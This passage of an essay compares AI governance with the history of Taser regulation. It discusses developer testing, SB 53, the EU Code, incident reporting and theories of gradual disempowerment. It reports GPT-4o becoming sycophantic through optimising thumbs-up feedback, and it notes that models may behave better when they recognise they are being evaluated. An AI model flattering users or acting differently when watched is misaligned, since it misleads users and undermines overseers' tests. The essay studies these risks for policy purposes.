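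The case partly supports the argument from small steps, because changes that each looked harmless combined into a harmful one. But OpenAI did examine the finished model, so the problem was not the lack of a trigger for review. OpenAI had no test for the fault, much as early Taser researchers checked volunteers' hearts before and after the shock but not during it. A regulator who repeated OpenAI's tests would have passed the update too. An independent examiner could have helped only by testing for different things or giving more weight to the testers' unease.

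### Who produces the evidence

Developers design most of the tests of their own models, interpret the results, and write the system cards that report them. Interpreting the results is becoming harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model had not crossed one of its capability thresholds, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

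A developer deserves some credit for publishing such doubts. TASER International's safety dossier on the M26 was confidential, whereas AI developers publish system cards that include many unflattering results. Outside groups, including METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test some models. The evidence on a leading AI model at launch is far better than the evidence on the M26 was in 2000.

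Much outside testing still depends on the developer's cooperation, because outsiders cannot fully test an unreleased model without access to it. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but does not require it to involve any. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version of Anthropic's policy guaranteed an independent review of a Risk Report only if the company had heavily redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also provides for external review.

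The European Code is stricter. Signatories must generally use independent evaluators, who must not depend financially on the developer, or explain why an exception applies. They must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samwald and colleagues intend the examples to help officials interpret the results for themselves. Five examples are too few to check a success rate, but the Office can ask for more.

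Testing AI is also difficult because a model that can recognise when someone is evaluating it might behave better during a test than afterwards. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of risk for that reason. Taser researchers never faced this problem, because a Taser works the same way in a laboratory as in the street. Independently repeating the developer's tests of a model would not solve it.

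### Harms that are hard to add up

Flattery harms most people only slightly, if at all. It might persuade someone to quit a job or ignore a doctor, and that person might not report it or know that a model update was partly to blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies heavily on news reports, so it is likely to miss such harms. Like the lists of Taser deaths, it doesn't count total uses, so it can't show how often harm occurs.

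SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" focuses on rare, severe events. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Thousands of separate conversations that each did a little harm would not normally qualify, even if the total harm was large. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from its public records law.

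The Code also covers more ordinary harm. A signatory must report within 10 days of learning that its model led to a death, and within 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Officials could therefore learn of harms like those the GPT-4o update might have caused. But someone must first establish, or reasonably suspect, that the model contributed. A person in crisis who talks to a chatbot may also be ill, lonely or using drugs, which makes the cause of the harm as hard to determine as it often is after a Taser shock.

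In other ways, AI developers are much better placed to count harms than the police are. Conversations with a hosted chatbot pass through its developer's computers, so the developer knows how many there are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Nobody can reliably calculate such a rate for deaths caused by Tasers in the United States. The company could also compare the rate before and after each update. The rate does not measure harm, because many of those people would have been in crisis anyway. The obstacles are users' privacy and the company's control over what it measures and publishes.

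### Uses nobody tested

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Its safety work had not focused primarily on such advice. A change in users' habits had given the model a sensitive new use.

A general-purpose model has no single proper function to depart from, so this is not quite function creep as Koops defined it. The bomb robot in Dallas did have a proper function, and killing a suspect was clearly a different use. The EU requires a new assessment when the intended purpose of a high-risk AI system changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this rule does not carry over to general-purpose models, because they have no single function.

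The lack of a fixed purpose also has an advantage. Nobody could assume that a general-purpose model would have only one use, so its developer has reason to test many, including deliberate misuse. The Code requires signatories to consider the software that others might reasonably build a model into, and to update their report if the model's uses change materially. A developer can also watch for new uses after release, which the manufacturer of the robot used in Dallas could not do.

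But no list of tests can cover every use. Manchester's police could not have learned from a general accuracy test whether an officer would notice a plausible mistake in a draft report. The developer is best placed to test a model's general abilities, while the organisation that uses it often has to test how well it does a particular job. Each may then assume that the other has done the testing.

### Theories of gradual risk

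Several writers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe through many small changes, without any one model suddenly taking control. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world in which people train increasingly powerful systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A company can more easily measure whether customers click or approve than whether it has improved their lives. Christiano worries that such systems will gradually shape society around the measurements, and that people will become less able to correct them. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o is a small example of the same problem, though people corrected it.

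The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a "decisive" catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples humanity. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and interact, weakening institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

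*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes. Competition could make each replacement sensible for the organisation that makes it, even if almost everyone would reject the final result. This could happen without any model malfunctioning or seeking power.

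These theories go beyond the argument about point releases. An examiner could study every version of a model, find each one safe, and still miss the dependence that develops when thousands of organisations adopt it. Detecting that dependence requires different evidence, such as how much work and decision-making people have handed over and whether they could take it back. Tasers also became standard equipment through decisions spread across thousands of buyers, but a department can give up Tasers much more easily than an economy could give up AI it had come to depend on.

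Gradual change gives people time to respond, which is the main reason to doubt the theories. Voters can demand laws, workers can organise, and customers can leave. Societies have adapted to electricity and the internet, though not painlessly. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could weaken people's ability to respond, because workers whom nobody needs have little leverage in a strike. This is plausible, but it depends on how completely AI replaces people, which is uncertain. The theories are also hard to test, because almost any bad news about AI fits a story of slow accumulation. Their supporters need to specify in advance what evidence would count against the theories.

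### How AI differs from a Taser

AI developers can withdraw a bad update far faster than the Taser's maker could withdraw a weapon. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. Many police officers were still carrying the Taser X26 eight years after its maker chose a lower charge for the next model.

Central control has limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. Even a hosted model can be hard to retire. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the company restored the old model for paying customers because some users were so attached to it. Organisations that have built a model into their work may object to losing it for more practical reasons.

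The same central control also spreads mistakes quickly. Police departments bought Tasers over many years, and cautious ones could learn from the others. OpenAI's update reached ChatGPT's users in two days, so no large group of later users could benefit from the first users' experience. A slower rollout would have helped only if the company was looking for the right signs. Its small trial before launch had produced only encouraging results.

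The pace of change also makes careful examination harder. Britain took nearly three years to authorise the TASER 10. In that time an AI developer may replace a model several times, leaving examiners to study a product that people no longer use. To keep up, examiners would have to rely more on automatic tests, comparisons with a version they had already examined, and monitoring after release. Models can also pose risks before release, and SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

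These differences support the case for releasing AI gradually. If a developer releases a modest improvement, people can find its faults while the stakes are fairly low, and the developer can undo it. If the developer instead saves two years of improvements for one release, users, regulators and the developer have to deal with all the consequences at once. A small change also makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem. OpenAI makes part of this case, arguing that real use helps reveal subtle faults its tests miss.

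Gradual release works best when a fault is easy to notice and its harm is reversible. Flattery was easy to notice, and most people who received too much praise probably came to little harm, though someone with a real eating disorder might have come to more. A model that gave useful help with a biological weapon would be much worse, because the user would have strong reason to keep quiet, and withdrawing the model would not undo what the user had learned. For dangers like that, developers need to test before release and compare each new version with the last one that outsiders examined.
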